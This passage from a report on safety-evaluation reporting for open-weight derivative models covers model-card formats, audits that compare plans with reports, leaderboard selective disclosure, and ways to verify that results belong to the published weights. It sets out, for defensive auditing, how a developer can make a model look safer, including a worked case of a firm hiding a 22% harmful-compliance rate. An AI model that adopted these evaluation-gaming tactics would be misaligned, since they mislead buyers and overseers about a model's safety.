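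The template is weaker on results. Its main safety table covers how the model responds to direct requests, rephrased requests, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, and attempts to defeat its safeguards. An entry might be "refuses 95% of direct requests". But many other items are checkboxes, such as "Refuses explicit self-harm instructions". A tick does not show how often the model refused or in how many trials, and an empty box could mean either that the model failed or that nobody tested it. For a few items the developer chooses between "resistant", "vulnerable" and "not tested", which removes that ambiguity. Benchmark scores are optional throughout, because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more important.

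| | *Every Eval Ever* | Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | Safety card (Chae and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, and whether it ran locally or through a hosted service | One standard name for each model, with release date and size | Base model and version, merging, sources of synthetic training data |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit, prompt template and others | Flags a missing temperature or length limit | Not requested |
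| Result | Score and how to interpret it | Score traced to the exact benchmark, subset and metric | Description of behaviour; benchmark scores optional |
| Evaluator | Recorded | Separates developers from outsiders | Human or automated judge; internal or external attack testers |
| Gaps | Blank fields allowed and marked | Shown to the reader | Separate section for what was not evaluated |

STREAM, a reporting standard published in 2025, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it report how the test relates to a real threat, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, how well people do on the same questions, and how the results support their conclusion. Reuel and colleagues class it as a partial reporting framework with no format for the test data. Most derivatives do not need tests of this kind, but uploaders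 of any derivative can explain what they conclude from their results, since a score of 22% means little without that explanation.

None of these formats was designed around the most important comparison for a derivative, which is with its base model under the same settings. The safety card has an item on whether the developer made this comparison, but the developer can complete it by ticking a box, without giving the results.

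### A minimum record for a derivative

The record below combines the most useful fields from these formats with the evaluation sections of the original model card. It reports the earlier 440-request comparison of Base-7B-Support with Base-7B. It also shows how a departure from the plan would look if the firm had registered the previous section's plan and then cut the testing short.

| Field | Entry for Base-7B-Support | Filled in by |
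|---|---|---|
| Weights tested | Hash of the published files, 16-bit | Software |
| Base model | Base-7B, version 1.0, with its hash | Software |
| Evaluator and date | The firm that made the derivative; 20 February 2027 | Author |
| Evaluation data | SORRY-Bench, all 440 requests, English, with version number | Software |
| Settings | Same for both models: recommended prompt template, no standing instructions, temperature 0.7, limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), one answer per request; name and version of the testing program | Software |
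| Judge | A named judge model and its instructions. Two people labelled 200 answers from each model; for both models, the judge caught 95% of compliant answers and correctly passed 99% of refusals | Both |
| Metrics | Harmful-compliance rate: derivative 97 of 440 (22.0%), base 44 of 440 (10.0%). Rise of 12.0 points, 95% interval 8 to 16. Corrected for judge errors: 22.4% and 9.6% | Software |
| Factors | Tested: type of request. Could matter but untested: language, length of conversation, the firm's standing instructions | Author |
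| Results by factor | Counts for all 44 categories attached. The derivative carried out at least half of the requests in five categories; the base did so in one | Software |
| Plan | Registered. Departures: one answer per request instead of five, and the harmless requests not run, because the firm brought the release forward | Author |
| Not tested | Refusal of harmless requests; Spanish; conversations of several turns; prompts written to defeat the safeguards; quantized copies | Author |
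| Conclusion | Less safe than Base-7B on direct harmful requests. The plan required the whole interval to lie below 5 points, so the derivative failed | Author |

The metrics entry gives counts as well as percentages, so a reader can recalculate the rates and a program can catch a typing error. The uploader should also attach the answers and verdicts, or explain how to get them if they are too dangerous to publish.

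The "not tested" entry overlaps with the factors field of the original model card, but it is a plain list that buyers can compare with their own plans. If the list includes Spanish, a firm that wants a Spanish customer-service model can see at once that it has no safety result to rely on.

Each item that the uploader might have tested should have one of three labels: tested, not tested, or tested with the result withheld. The third label is for cases such as a test whose details would help an attacker. With these labels, an uploader who wants to hide a bad result has to make a false statement instead of just leaving the result out, and a log or a former employee could later contradict that statement.

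An uploader who has run no safety tests can still publish a useful record with only the hash, the base model and the words "no safety tests run on these weights". This takes a minute to write, and readers then know not to assume that the base model's results still apply. A hobbyist who registered no plan can write "none" in the plan field.

Most of the record fits the blocks in the *Every Eval Ever* format. The base model's paired result, the plan, and the "not tested" list have no obvious place there, so the format's maintainers would probably need to add fields for them.

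### Does a longer form hide what matters?

Chae and colleagues acknowledge this objection, citing legal research that compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can displace more useful information. They respond that people who build on open models are more expert than ordinary consumers. They also advise against overloading the form, although their own template has nine sections and dozens of boxes.

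Even if expert readers can cope with a long form, writers still have to fill it in. In the ARRIVE trial, authors faced with 38 items improved most on reporting food and lighting, which are easy to describe but do little to help readers judge whether the results are biased. An uploader with a long safety template could similarly fill in the model's size and intended uses and leave the safety results until later. Hair and colleagues recommend starting with a few items that matter most.

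A short checklist does not solve the problem by itself, since giving peer reviewers only ten items made no clear difference. A structured record helps because software can complete much of it. In the table above, the testing program can fill in six of the twelve fields and part of a seventh from its own log. That leaves the author five short entries that a program could not write reliably. Software can also put the conclusion, the main result and the "not tested" list at the top of the page and collapse the rest.

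Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards on similar reasoning. They argue that another form for evaluators to fill in would duplicate work, and that people have rarely adopted such forms. Their system therefore collects information that is already public. However, most derivatives have no results to collect until someone tests them.

### Will uploaders flatter their own models?

Some developers will fill in the form inaccurately. The 24 manuscripts at BMJ Open show how inaccurate a self-completed form can be even when nobody has much to gain, and a firm selling a model has a stronger motive to misreport. Chae and colleagues accept that developers may disclose selectively. They also warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer publishes measurements that make a model look safer without making it safer. They suggest outside audits and checks by the hub as partial remedies.

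The Nature study is somewhat encouraging, because most authors who had not used blinding admitted it once the journal asked. But they risked little by admitting it, since they only had to report what they had done and blinding was not required. An uploader, however, may lose customers by reporting a 12-point rise in harmful compliance. If buyers or hubs treat "not tested" as harshly as a bad result, uploaders will also have less reason to admit that they did not test. A hub that wants truthful records should at first accept any complete answer, including an unfavourable one.

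Stating who ran each evaluation helps readers discount self-reported results, and listing an outside evaluator's result next to the uploader's lets them compare the two. Neither guarantees that the uploader's figure is correct, but the record is precise enough for someone else to test it.

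## How to check a report against its plan

When an uploader's plan and report are both public, anyone can compare them and look for outcome switching, which means reporting results other than the planned ones without saying so. Medical researchers have compared clinical trial plans and reports in this way for more than twenty years. They usually find a lot of switching, and journals have seldom corrected it.

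### How COMPare audited five journals

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, under which authors should report every planned outcome and explain any change.

For each trial, the team looked for a protocol, or full trial plan, dated before the trial began. If they found none, they used the registry entry as it stood when the trial began. One researcher searched the article and its appendices for each planned outcome, a second checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. The article's wording did not have to match the plan's. If the authors declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, because there are often good reasons to depart from a plan.

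Only nine of the 67 trials passed. The investigators had planned 97 primary outcomes. They reported 74 correctly, presented four as secondary outcomes and left out 19. They also left out 367 of 818 planned secondary outcomes, and added 365 outcomes without saying they were not in the plan.

These totals depend partly on the coding rules. The team counted each time point as a separate outcome, so they found 21 undeclared outcomes in one trial that had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years. The trial's investigators objected that this exaggerated the problem. One missing secondary outcome was also enough to fail a trial. The number of trials that left out at least one primary outcome altogether, 13 (19%), is a better measure of serious switching.

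### What became of the correction letters

The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials that failed. The journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, online |
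| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online |

Only one letter led to a formal correction of a trial's outcomes, at the *BMJ*.

Some editors rejected the standard itself. The *New England Journal* told the team that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and did not have space for every outcome. Goldacre and colleagues replied that the journals had found space for about five unplanned outcomes per trial. The *New England Journal* also said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but doing so had taken the team one to seven hours per trial.

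Editors at *Annals* argued that plans can be mistaken and registry entries out of date, and said they relied mainly on protocols. The team answered that CONSORT allows changes if authors declare them, and that none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol dating from before the trial began. One article listed its protocol as available on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug company said it was confidential. *JAMA* complained that the letters were vague, and also rejected the more detailed ones the team sent later.

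The *New England Journal* also gave journalists a list of six alleged errors in the coding of one trial. Goldacre and colleagues say the editors were wrong about all six, and in one case had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. They acknowledge two coding errors among 756 discrepancies. Their account may be one-sided because they were a party to the dispute, but they published their coding sheets and the correspondence for others to check.

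A second 2019 paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, also titled *COMPare*, describes how the investigators behind 20 of the trials replied to the published letters. Some argued that a plan only has to be final before anyone learns which patients received which treatment. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of picking favourable results, but readers still need to know that the plan changed.

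### How common switching is

Before public registries, researchers needed special access for this kind of audit. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan and colleagues, 2004) used the protocols of trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995. In 62% of the trials, the investigators changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. When asked, 42 of 49 investigators denied having unreported outcomes, despite clear evidence that they did. An auditor should therefore check the documents as well as ask the author.

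Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 147 trials against their registry entries. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reports that 22 of the articles had a primary outcome that was not in the registry, and 15 left out a registered one.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 audits, nearly all medical. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary one. Of the studies with a discrepancy, only 4% to 19% disclosed one. The audits differed widely, and the rate of primary outcome discrepancies showed no clear trend over time.

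Frequent switching does not prove that researchers intend to mislead. In the same review, 49% to 66% of discrepancies favoured a statistically significant result, and studies with discrepancies were no more likely than others to report a significant result. Some switches are probably oversights, but readers can't tell an oversight from an attempt to hide a bad result if authors don't disclose the change.

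Departures from registered plans were also common in psychology, according to studies by Claesen and colleagues (2021) and van den Akker and colleagues (2023 and 2024), which Cummins and colleagues cite. The van den Akker studies also found that authors often failed to disclose these departures. In *Discrepancy review* (2022), reviewers compared manuscripts submitted to a tobacco research journal and a personality psychology journal with their registrations. Of the ten they checked in detail, nine departed from the planned main analysis and seven from the planned sample size, and no author had disclosed either kind of change. Many plans were also too vague to check properly.

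### Why someone has to do the comparison

A registry makes switching detectable, but it changes little if nobody compares the entries with the reports. Most medical peer reviewers don't check the registry, but in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, 88.8% of reviewers who found a discrepancy mentioned it in their comments.

However, giving reviewers the registry information does not seem to be enough. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested this at 13 medical journals in a randomised trial, *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials*. Agreement between registered and published outcomes was an estimated 6 points lower when reviewers had the extra information (90% interval from 27 points lower to 15 points higher).

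Assigning the comparison to one person may work better. In *Discrepancy review*, journals assigned a reviewer solely to make this comparison, and authors acted on most of that reviewer's comments. The study covered only 21 manuscripts and had no control group, so it shows that the approach is practical but not how much switching it prevents. The result fits with the earlier trial at BMJ Open, in which authors improved their reports after someone checked the text against the CONSORT checklist.

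### What switching looks like for a model

An uploader has more ways to switch than a medical investigator, because a test result depends on so many settings.

| What changes | How it can make a derivative look safer |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The uploader drops a test that went badly and reports another |
| Subset | The uploader leaves out the categories with the most failures |
| Judge | The new judge misses more of the harmful answers |
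| Temperature | At 0, the model may never give a harmful answer that it sometimes gives at 0.7 |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | The uploader adds instructions to refuse, which users will not have |
| Checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) | The uploader tests one version and publishes another |

Any of these changes can be legitimate. For instance, if a customer-service product always runs at temperature 0, a test at 0 may be more relevant to its customers than the planned test at 0.7. The uploader should explain the change and publish both results.

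A well-known case of a switched checkpoint involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Meta had customised the version it submitted to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, to appeal to human voters. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), and they then added the publicly downloadable version.

### Selective disclosure on a leaderboard

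Few derivatives have registered plans, so there is little to audit yet, but Chatbot Arena provides good evidence of selective disclosure in AI. Its users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested several versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose to release. It counted 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4 came out.

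Picking the best of several scores inflates the result here too, even when the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the 17-point gap is noise, but a developer who can withdraw the lower score benefits from it. If 27 equally good versions had margins of this size, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

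The team's simulation is less convincing. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, replied that the simulated gain depends on a spread between versions that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. It also said that any developer may test several versions, that this policy had been public since March 2024, and that the two scores for the same model had overlapping confidence intervals.

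Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena is right that new votes gradually remove the luck from a released model's score, but those votes do not show how the other 26 versions performed. Willison similarly objected that Arena's first reply did not address the problem of developers choosing their best score and quietly withdrawing the rest. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

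Arena has since adopted part of this. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions privately, but Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy, as updated in April 2026, also requires written confirmation that the model tested before release is identical to the one the developer intends to release. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. These rules address lucky scores and switched checkpoints, but developers can still withhold the results of versions they do not release.

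A lucky score on a fixed benchmark stays on the model card until someone tests the model again, because no new votes come in to correct it as they do on a vote-based leaderboard.

### An audit procedure

The auditor first uses the registry's version history to retrieve the plan as it stood before the first test, because a later version may already include changes made after testing began. Before reading the model card, the auditor lists each planned result and setting on its own row. This makes it harder to overlook anything the uploader left out.

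The list of items to compare should be short. In *Discrepancy review*, comparing 18 features took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial and 210 minutes for a study registered on the Open Science Framework, a general research registry. With eight guiding questions, reviewers needed 28 minutes for a trial and 50 for an Open Science Framework study. For a derivative, the most important items are the weights, requests, settings, judge, main result and decision rule.

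Next, the auditor searches the card and its attachments for each item in the plan and gives the item one of the codes below. The auditor then searches the card for results that were not in the plan.

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| As planned | The uploader reports the item as specified, in whatever words |
| Declared change | The uploader gives the planned version, the new version and the reason |
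| Undeclared change | The uploader gives a different version without saying that the plan differed |
| Missing | The item is in the plan but not in the card or its attachments |
| Added | The result is not in the plan, and the uploader does not say so |
| Cannot tell | The plan or the card is too vague to compare |

A report that gives only the new setting has not declared the change, because someone who reads "temperature 0" on a model card has no reason to suspect that the plan specified 0.7.

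The auditor also needs a fixed rule for which discrepancies are serious, because the reviewers in *Discrepancy review* often disagreed about this when they relied on their own judgement. A simple rule is to call a discrepancy serious if it could change the main result or the decision based on it. An extra result on an unrelated test would then be minor.

A second person should code the same card separately. The auditor then sends the coding sheet to the uploader, allows perhaps a week for a reply, and publishes the sheet with any reply. Given COMPare's experience, auditors should not depend on the uploader's permission to publish. The audit assumes the reported numbers are true, and checking them is a separate job.

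### A worked audit

Suppose the firm behind Base-7B-Support registered a plan to test the model on all 440 SORRY-Bench requests at temperature 0.7, with one answer to each. In that test, the model complied with 97 requests (22.0%). The firm then tested it on 160 of the requests at temperature 0, got eight harmful answers (5.0%), and reported only the second result on the model card.

| Item | Plan | Model card | Code |
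|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the final version | Same hash | As planned |
| Requests | 440 | 160 | Undeclared change, serious |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0 | Undeclared change, serious |
| Judge | A named model and version | "Automatic judge" | Cannot tell |
| Main result | Rise in harmful compliance over Base-7B | The derivative's rate only | Missing, serious |
| Decision rule | Whole 95% interval for the rise below 5 points | "Suitable for general use" | Missing, serious |
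| Harmless requests | 250 from XSTest | Nothing | Missing, serious |
| Truthfulness | Nothing | 71% on a public test | Added, minor |

Missing results for harmless requests count as serious here because the harmful-compliance rate means little without them.

The auditor can complete this table without knowing about the 97 failures. The two documents show that the firm changed the test, but not what happened when it ran the original one. To find that out, the auditor has to ask the firm for its log or download the model and run the planned test.

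Luck can't plausibly explain the lower figure once the original result is known. A random 160 of the 440 requests would include about 35 of the 97 failures, give or take eight. To get only eight failures, the firm must have benefited from its choice of requests, the lower temperature or both.

The auditor can use the log to separate these effects. If 14 of the 160 requests succeeded in the original test at temperature 0.7, a rate of 8.8%, then choosing the subset accounts for about 13 points of the 17-point drop, and changing the temperature accounts for about 4. The auditor should also check whether the 160 requests are those in the 16 categories with the fewest failures.

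An honest deviation note on the card could read:

> As planned, we tested 440 requests at temperature 0.7. The model carried out 97 (22.0%), against 44 (10.0%) for Base-7B, so it failed our registered safety limit. After seeing this result, we tested 160 requests from the 16 categories closest to customer service, at temperature 0, the setting our product uses. The model carried out eight (5.0%). This second figure does not apply to other uses or settings. We did not run the planned test on harmless requests.

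The note lists the planned result first, then what changed, why, and whether the firm had seen the scores before making the changes. The auditor would then recode the requests and temperature as declared changes, and the main result and decision would no longer be missing. The judge would still be coded "cannot tell". The harmless requests would also become a declared change, but buyers would still have no result for them.

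If the firm never ran the planned test, the note should include that fact. Because few researchers disclose their changes unprompted, the reporting form should require the uploader to fill in the entry for departures from the plan.

### Checking at scale with RegCheck

Auditing every card by hand would take too long. RegCheck, which Cummins and colleagues first described in January 2026, automates part of the work with a language model. The user supplies a registration and a paper and chooses which features to compare. For each feature, the software finds the most relevant passages in both documents by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. A language model then gives a verdict of "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence", with quotations so the user can check it. By default, the software handles each feature separately so a mistake on one does not influence the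 next.

RegCheck's accuracy is still unknown. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Cummins and colleagues report only their impression that it is generally very accurate, and advise users to verify everything. They plan to test whether it agrees with human coders as often as the coders agree with one another, and to try it on artificial documents with planted discrepancies.

RegCheck's worked example, an invented diabetes trial, shows the tool's usefulness and two of its limits. RegCheck flags a switched primary outcome and a small change in a kidney-function threshold that a tired reader could easily miss. It also flags the sample size as a deviation, even though the trial's paper explains that the trial stopped early. COMPare's rules would count this disclosed change as correct reporting. When RegCheck cannot find a planned secondary outcome in the paper, it returns "insufficient evidence"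 instead of calling the outcome missing. This is sensible, since the result may be in a supplement. But dropped outcomes are among the most common faults, so a person has to follow up these verdicts as well as the deviations.

Cummins and colleagues are extending the same approach to compare a paper's description of its analysis with the code. *Frontier Lag* comes with a web tool that looks up which models a published paper tested and how far those models were behind the best available. The tool does not compare papers with their plans, but the audit behind it shows how often such a comparison would fail because papers omit the necessary information. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of testing, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on.

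If both the plan and the report are structured records, ordinary software can compare the hashes, request counts and temperatures exactly, without a language model. RegCheck or a similar tool is more useful for free text, such as the reason for a change or a claim that a model is "suitable for general use".

Even a fairly accurate tool would raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5% of unchanged items, and its errors were independent, about 40% of faultless cards with ten items would get at least one flag. A person should therefore confirm each flag before anyone publishes it. A registry could estimate how often the tool misses discrepancies by planting one in each of 50 real cards and counting how many the tool finds. Even if it found all 50, it might miss up to about 6% of such discrepancies in general use.

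## How to verify that the results belong to the published weights

Comparing a model card with its plan reveals missing or altered results, but only if the reported numbers are true. Suppose the firm behind Base-7B-Support corrects its card so that it covers every planned test, and reports a harmful-compliance rate of 5% on all 440 SORRY-Bench requests at temperature 0.7. Users who download the model would find a rate of 22%. A card can be complete and still mislead in several ways:

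- The firm tested other weights, such as an earlier version with stronger safeguards.
- The firm invented the number.
- The settings were different from those on the card. For example, the firm gave the model a hidden instruction to refuse.
- The firm trained the model on the test requests, so the low score is real but doesn't carry over to other requests.
- The model was not made from Base-7B, so the comparison with the "base model" is meaningless.

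The checks below start with the one that takes the fewest resources. Cryptographers designed the most resource-intensive ones mainly for models whose weights are secret, so they are not the most useful here, where anyone can download an open-weight derivative and test it again.

### A hash and a signature on the weights

To sign a model, the uploader computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes in a document called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the uploader signed the manifest, recompute the hashes from the downloaded files, and compare them with the list.

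The signature protects against someone who breaks into the firm's hub account. They could replace the weights and edit the hash on the card to match, but they couldn't produce a valid signature without the firm's private key.

Hashing a 14-gigabyte model takes less than a minute on an ordinary computer, and signing the short manifest takes almost no time regardless of the model's size. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released free software for signing models.

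A valid signature shows that the firm vouches for these files, but not that it tested them. It is still useful because the firm can't dismiss a bad independent result by claiming that the evaluator had the wrong version.

### Every request, answer and judgement

The firm can also publish a log of each request, the model's full answer, the judge's verdict and the settings. At 1,024 tokens per answer, 440 answers come to less than 2 megabytes of text. Readers can then recount the verdicts, read some of the answers or run a different judge over them.

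If the answers are genuine but the verdicts are false, a reader can find out quickly. If a card reports a rate of 5% but the correct rate for its answers is 22%, at least 17 in every 100 verdicts must be wrong. A reader who checks the verdicts on 17 randomly chosen answers has a 96% chance of finding at least one that is wrong. A single wrong verdict could be an ordinary judge error, so the reader should check more answers before accusing anyone.

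A log of answers cannot prove which model wrote them. The firm could log answers from a safer model, and anyone who recounted them would still get 5%. Faking a log takes more work than faking one number, because the firm has to fabricate hundreds of plausible answers, but another language model could write them in minutes.

Much of the software for such logs already exists. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, writes structured logs, and its companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presents work by the institute and the EvalEval Coalition. A converter described by IBM Research turns Inspect's logs into records for *Every Eval Ever*, the coalition's shared format. An uploader who tests with Inspect can therefore produce a structured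 record with little extra work.

Test maintainers also use these logs as evidence. Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that now maintains Inspect Evals, asks anyone who finds a fault in a test to upload logs that demonstrate it (*inspect-evals 0.30.0*, 2026).

Logs and code are not always enough to reconstruct a claim. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), an audit of Inspect Evals, notes that the meaning of a score often depends on unwritten rules and on what the maintainers know. One such rule is how to treat missing results. If a model returns 40 empty answers out of 440, counting them as refusals gives a lower harmful-compliance rate than leaving them out.

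For a derivative that uses software tools, the log has to include the model's actions as well as its final answer, which can make it very long. UK AISI's *Transect* (2026) introduces free software that uses language models to divide up and interpret these logs and turns them into an interactive report. The institute warns that these language models can be wrong, so reviewers need to check the passages behind each judgement.

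When some answers are too dangerous to publish, the firm can publish a hash of the log and give the log itself to an auditor, who can confirm that nobody has changed it since the hash was published.

### A rerun by someone else

A rerun is the first check that tests the published weights directly. The evaluator downloads the files, confirms the hash, and recreates the settings from the card. They then run the model on randomly chosen requests, score the answers with the same judge, and compare the result with the one on the card. Retraining the derivative from its recipe can't replace this check, because a different seed can produce a noticeably different model.

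A small spot check can expose a false model card if the reported rate of harmful answers is far from the true rate. Suppose the card reports 5% and the true rate is 22%. An evaluator who sends random requests can expect more harmful answers than the card implies. The evaluator chooses a threshold in advance and flags the card if the number of harmful answers reaches it. The binomial distribution gives the probability of reaching that threshold at each rate.

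| Requests run | Harmful answers needed to flag the card | Chance of flagging an accurate 5% card | Chance of catching a true rate of 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4 | 4.9% | 89% |
| 48 | 7 | 0.9% | 93% |
| 100 | 12 | 0.4% | Over 99% |

I would use 48 answers as the default. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a rented graphics processor (GPU) at 202 tokens per second, for $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. At that speed and price, 48 answers of 1,024 tokens each would take about four minutes and cost six cents, not counting the judge.

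An evaluator who checks 1,000 accurate cards this way would wrongly flag about nine, so they should do a full rerun after a flag before anyone publishes an accusation. Small lies are much harder to catch. If the true rate were 8% instead of 22%, the evaluator would need about 550 requests to match the error rates in the first row, which is more than SORRY-Bench contains.

A failed check shows that the card doesn't match the model, but not why. The firm may have tested other weights, used other settings or made up the figure. It may also have made an honest mistake, such as using the wrong prompt template. With a full log, the evaluator can look at individual requests and narrow down the cause. The wording will often differ even when nothing is wrong, because answers at temperature 0.7 are partly random and different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the evaluator should compare rates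 rather than exact text.

Independent evaluators have already tested models far larger than most derivatives. NIST describes a first joint exercise in which the US and UK institutes and other members of their international network tested the open model Llama-3.1 405B to compare testing methods, not to produce new safety findings. For *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran five safety benchmarks on 24 prominent models in 2024. Thirteen of the models they list had no earlier published result on any of the five benchmarks, even for a previous version.

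Reruns remain uncommon in developers' own reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the reports, the developers had copied at least some of their comparison scores from elsewhere. Models with technical reports tend to be prominent, so third-party tests are probably even rarer for ordinary derivatives.

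The practical obstacles to verification are shrinking. Evaluators can use reviewed versions of many tests instead of writing their own. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how volunteers for Inspect Evals work in five-week cohorts, with a project manager and a peer reviewing each plan. Evaluators also no longer need their own hardware. Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, tested six open models on a difficult private engineering benchmark entirely on Hugging Face's computers. But attention still goes mainly to well-known models. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in a project comparing how leading models behave as autonomous agents.

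### Attestation by secure hardware

A rerun requires someone other than the uploader to do the testing. With secure hardware, the uploader can run the test and produce evidence that others can check. The hardware is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the owner cannot read or alter. Schnabl and colleagues designed an audit around one:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image. A chip signs a measurement of that image with a key that nobody can extract.
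2. The model's provider and the auditor check the signature, then send in the encrypted weights and the encrypted test.
3. The enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the test data, then runs the test.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties those hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

A user of Base-7B-Support could hash the downloaded weights and compare the result with the hash in the signed statement, called the attestation. A match would rule out swapped weights and invented numbers, as well as hidden settings if the settings are part of the attested code. If a second model judges the answers, it has to run inside an enclave too, or the attestation won't cover its verdicts.

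Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Amazon's cloud using Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights rounded to 4 bits to fit in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic chat.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
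| GPU, no enclave, 16-bit weights | $0.12 | 202 |

The test therefore cost 2.2 times as much in the enclave as on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues' figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the ordinary processor. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Generating 440 answers of 1,024 tokens each would take nearly three days and cost about $26 in the enclave, compared with 37 minutes and 54 cents on the GPU.

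Most of this overhead comes from the slow processor. Some newer GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, support secure execution, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times on these. They had not built that version, and they noted that secure execution did not yet work across several GPUs, so the method would not work for the largest models.

Rounding the weights to 4 bits creates another problem, because the attested result then applies to the rounded copy. The enclave can make the copy itself and sign a statement linking its hash to the original's. This proves that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave the same. The rounded model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test and the 16-bit version scored 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. An uploader who publishes 16-bit weights needs an attestation for those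 weights.

Users also have to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. An attestation doesn't stop the firm from running ten tests and showing only the best result. A firm that controls the machine could disconnect it before a bad result reaches the public log. The enclave could log the start of each test so that a missing result is visible.

Attestable audits are still at the prototype stage. Hugging Face's token for tests run on its own computing service works on a similar principle, but readers have to trust Hugging Face instead of a chip maker.

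### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The uploader first publishes a commitment to the weights, which, like a hash, makes any later change to them detectable. When the model answers a request, the uploader's software produces a proof that the answer came from running those weights on that request. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

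Generating the proof is slow because it must cover all the model's arithmetic. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the well-known system zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The proof took 388 seconds to generate and 2.4 seconds to check, and was 183 kilobytes. *DiFR* (2025) reports 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter version, plus 986 seconds for the commitment. For a different system, it reports 2,646 seconds per token on the 7-billion-parameter model.

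The time needed to prove the results of a whole safety test depends on how much text each proof can cover. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from the larger Llama would take 18 days to prove, which assumes a separate proof for every token. On that assumption, proving 440 answers of 1,024 tokens from the seven-billion-parameter model would take more than five years. But once an answer exists, a model can process all of it in one pass. If one proof could cover that pass, the 440 answers would take about two days. The proof would also have to cover the random choice of each token at temperature 0.7.

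Researchers are trying to reduce the cost in several ways:

- Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves each layer of the model separately, so that many computers can share the work. The proofs for a 12-layer model come to about 83 kilobytes. An auditor can save time by checking only the most important layers, but has to check all of them for the full guarantee.
- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* drops the requirement to keep everything secret. The software commits to all the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals those along a path through the network, together with the weights involved. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. Revealing weights is no loss if they are already public.
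- *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with proofs whose size and checking time stay constant.

These are research systems, and most open-weight derivatives don't need them. A zero-knowledge proof is useful when a company wants to prove something about a model without releasing it. When the weights are public, an outsider can run a four-minute spot check instead. Proofs could still be useful when a firm publishes a derivative and also sells access to it through its own servers, since customers may want evidence that the firm is serving the published version.

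### Checking the named parent

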